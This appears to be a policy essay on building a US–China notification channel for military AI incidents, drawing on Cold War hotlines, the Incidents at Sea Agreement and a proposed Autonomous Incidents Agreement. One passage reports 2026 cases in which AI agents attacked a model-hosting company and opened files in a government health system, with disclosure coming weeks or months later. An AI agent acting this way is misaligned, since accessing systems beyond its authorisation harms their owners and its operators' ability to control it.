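The use of the US–Soviet hotline during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is a good model for an AI notification. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Soviet leaders could have mistaken this for the start of American air strikes on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell them what had happened to the ship and that the aircraft were going there only to investigate. The Soviet Union passed the message on to Egypt.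 Johnson did not have to explain why Israel had attacked, which he did not know, and if the aircraft had gone on to bomb Egypt, everyone would soon have known that he had lied.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of each other's formations, forbade simulated attacks such as aiming guns at a passing ship, and set signals for announcing manoeuvres. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. This gave each navy a regular chance to ask about an odd manoeuvre without starting a diplomatic dispute. But the agreement could not stop deliberate provocation. In February 1988, Soviet vessels intentionally bumped two US warships in the Black Sea.

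In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Staff work around the clock and exchange notifications in fixed formats, for example before a ballistic missile test launch. They use the same forms in quiet years as they would in a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and Russia extended the centers' role to cyber crises in 2013. That would be a precedent for adding AI incidents to an existing military line instead of building a new one.

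These arrangements survived much hostility, but governments can leave them easily. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. War on the Rocks suggests that even such a departure can be useful as an early warning. That may be true, but Russia's hostility was already clear by 2023.

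### When Beijing did not take the call

China and the United States already have several direct communication lines, but Beijing has repeatedly refused to use them when relations were bad. According to UA.News, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since.

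The most instructive refusal came in February 2023, in an incident that didn't involve AI. A Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and China's foreign ministry publicly expressed regret, describing it as a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. After a US fighter shot it down, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon said China declined. The two defence ministers could have used a private call to explore China's claim that the flight was unplanned, so by declining, China gave up a chance to support that claim.

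Several explanations fit this behaviour. Beijing may treat a conversation as a favour to withdraw when it is displeased, whereas Washington thinks the line matters most in a crisis. Chinese officers may lack the authority to say anything until the political leadership has decided on a position. Chinese officials have also argued that safety mechanisms make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, just as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. Better equipment would not remove any of these obstacles.

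A written channel would reduce the damage somewhat. A minister who takes a phone call has to respond to the caller, but an officer can read a text message and pass it to superiors without replying. So an American warning that a drone was out of control might still reach Chinese commanders during a political freeze. But American questions would go unanswered, and a freeze could also stop China from warning about its own systems.

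Military talks between the two countries offered some better signs in 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports an earlier session in Hawaii in May. Experts cited by Kommersant consider these mechanisms suitable only for tactical incidents, such as an accidental collision. They could still help with AI incidents, since an uncrewed boat ramming a frigate would begin as a tactical incident.

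### Rules for machines that meet at sea

In 2021 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. They modelled it on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and intended it for autonomous military vehicles operating near each other, especially at sea and in the air. Governments would agree in advance how these vehicles should behave when they meet and how to share information about incidents. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that a captain could tell whether a person was steering the boat ahead.

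Such rules could have helped the two hypothetical undersea fleets that clashed over active sonar. If both states had agreed not to treat sonar as a hostile act and not to jam it, engineers could have written these rules into the software. A program might follow them more consistently than a nervous crew. But a rival that knows the rules can exploit them, for example by using permitted manoeuvres to force an autonomous boat out of a strait. Each side would have to reveal enough about how its vehicles behave to prevent accidents, but not so much that the other could easily take advantage.

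No governments have publicly concluded such an agreement. The United States and China may find it easiest to extend the rules their officers reviewed in Shanghai, which the two militaries wrote with crewed ships and aircraft in mind. The officers also discussed topics for the 2027 working group in Shanghai, but neither Chinese account of the meeting mentions uncrewed vehicles.

States that endorse the US-led Political Declaration of 2023 promise to test their own military AI, train the people who use it, and keep the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The last promise would be very useful after an accident. But the declaration is not legally binding, China has not endorsed it, and it does not require states to tell other governments about errors.

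### What the first message could contain

If a channel existed and an armed, uncrewed American boat had just fired on a Chinese coastguard ship, Beijing would want to know five things. The duty officer in Washington could provide some of them much more easily than others.

| What Beijing would ask | What Washington could say within an hour | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The time, the place and the type of boat | Operators misreport, or China knows more about the damage |
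| Whose system was it? | Usually known for a military boat | A contractor or a company was running the software |
| Did anyone authorize it? | Whether the capital gave an order | A local commander may have given one |
| Is it still running? | Known if the control link works | Jamming, damage, or a boat designed to work without a link |
| What will you do now? | Whatever leaders have decided | Leaders cannot agree, or the boat does not obey |

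The description of the event is risky because early accounts can be wrong. An hour after the *Vincennes* fired in 1988, its headquarters mistakenly believed the ship had shot down an F-14. Under a rule requiring a full account within the hour, the United States would have sent that error to Tehran as an official statement. The form should therefore separate what sensors recorded from what people concluded, and allow "not yet known" as an answer to any question.

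Establishing who owns a system can take much longer when it is a software agent than when it is a boat. Two civilian incidents in 2026 illustrate the possible delays. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July. Another OpenAI agent opened files in an Australian Medicare system on 18 June, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

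Even if a government's military keeps a good register of its vehicles, the government may not know about AI agents run by its country's companies. Suppose an American company's agents had entered a Chinese power network on 11 July, but the company didn't discover that they were its own until 20 July. If Beijing had asked on 14 July whether the agents were American, an honest US official might have answered that the government knew of no such operation. Beijing would have had trouble telling the official's ignorance from a lie. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a similar case. He thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

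Beijing would most want to know whether anyone had authorized the action, but this is also the answer from Washington it would be least likely to believe. Washington could quickly confirm that neither the president nor the defense secretary had given an order. To rule out a regional commander, an operator or an intruder, investigators would have to examine logs and interview people, which would take more than an hour. In an honest first message, US officials would therefore say that they had found no order and were still looking.

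The last two questions are more promising because the answers concern the next few minutes and Beijing can check them by watching what happens. Washington might report that it had ordered all similar boats in the area to stop and turn east by 03:30. Chinese commanders would then know which movements to expect and be less likely to mistake a withdrawing boat for an attacking one. The message should end by saying when the next update will come. If officials promise an update at 05:00 and have learned nothing by then, they can still send a message saying so.

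### Cheap talk, deception and practice

Critics can fairly object that either state could easily send a false message through the channel, so a bare claim of an accident would be little more credible by hotline than by press release. The promise to turn the boats around can make the claim more credible, because a state would be less willing to make that promise if the claim were false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 40% chance that the shooting was planned. It expects the boats to turn as promised 90% of the time after an accident, but only 30% of the time after a planned attack, since a planner usually wants them to stay. Beijing's estimate of the chance that the shooting was planned then falls to 18% if the boats turn and rises to 82% if they don't.

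These figures assume that Washington controls its boats. If jamming or faulty software made them obey only 40% of the time even after a real accident, a successful turn would lower the suspicion only to 33%, and a failure to turn would raise it only to 44%. A working way to recall a vehicle therefore makes its owner's apology more believable, as well as preventing accidents.

A dishonest government could still use the channel to gain time. It might report a malfunction, ask the victim to hold fire for an hour, and use that hour to strike again. The victim can limit the danger by keeping its forces on alert while it waits, and by giving more weight to promises with short deadlines, since a false promise to change course within ten minutes would gain the attacker only ten minutes. The victim should also be careful with its replies, because a government that asks about the damage may be checking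 how well its attack worked.

The best argument for the channel is that it would cost little and people could practise using it before a crisis. It needs a secure link, translators, a few officers on each shift, an agreed form, and a list of people who can order a system to stop. Each government would benefit from compiling that list even if it never sent a message. A joint exercise twice a year would show whether the trade officials could reach the armed forces and how long it took to get permission to answer.

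Exercises would do less to build trust. A government that planned to lie in a serious crisis would have good reason to report minor incidents honestly beforehand, so honest reports of small incidents are weak evidence that it would be honest about a large one. But regular use would make silence easier to interpret. If Chinese officers had answered every weekly test for two years and then stopped during a crisis, American commanders could rule out a broken line or an untrained clerk, conclude that someone had probably decided not to answer, and stop waiting for a reply.

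Disputes over definitions may be less of a problem than they appear. The two governments could start with a narrow list of incidents involving uncrewed military vehicles and software agents in critical infrastructure, and let either side report anything else it wished. They would disagree about borderline cases, but a government that sends an unnecessary warning loses little. They would find it harder to decide whether to report incidents that the other side has not noticed. If an American drone strayed into Chinese airspace and came back undetected, a report would reveal both the error and a gap in China's radar coverage, and Washington would be strongly tempted to keep quiet.

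A broader agreement is unlikely to settle such questions soon. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. This makes the modest channel more attractive, since it requires neither side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. But officials would have to judge each message without any independent check on the software behind it.
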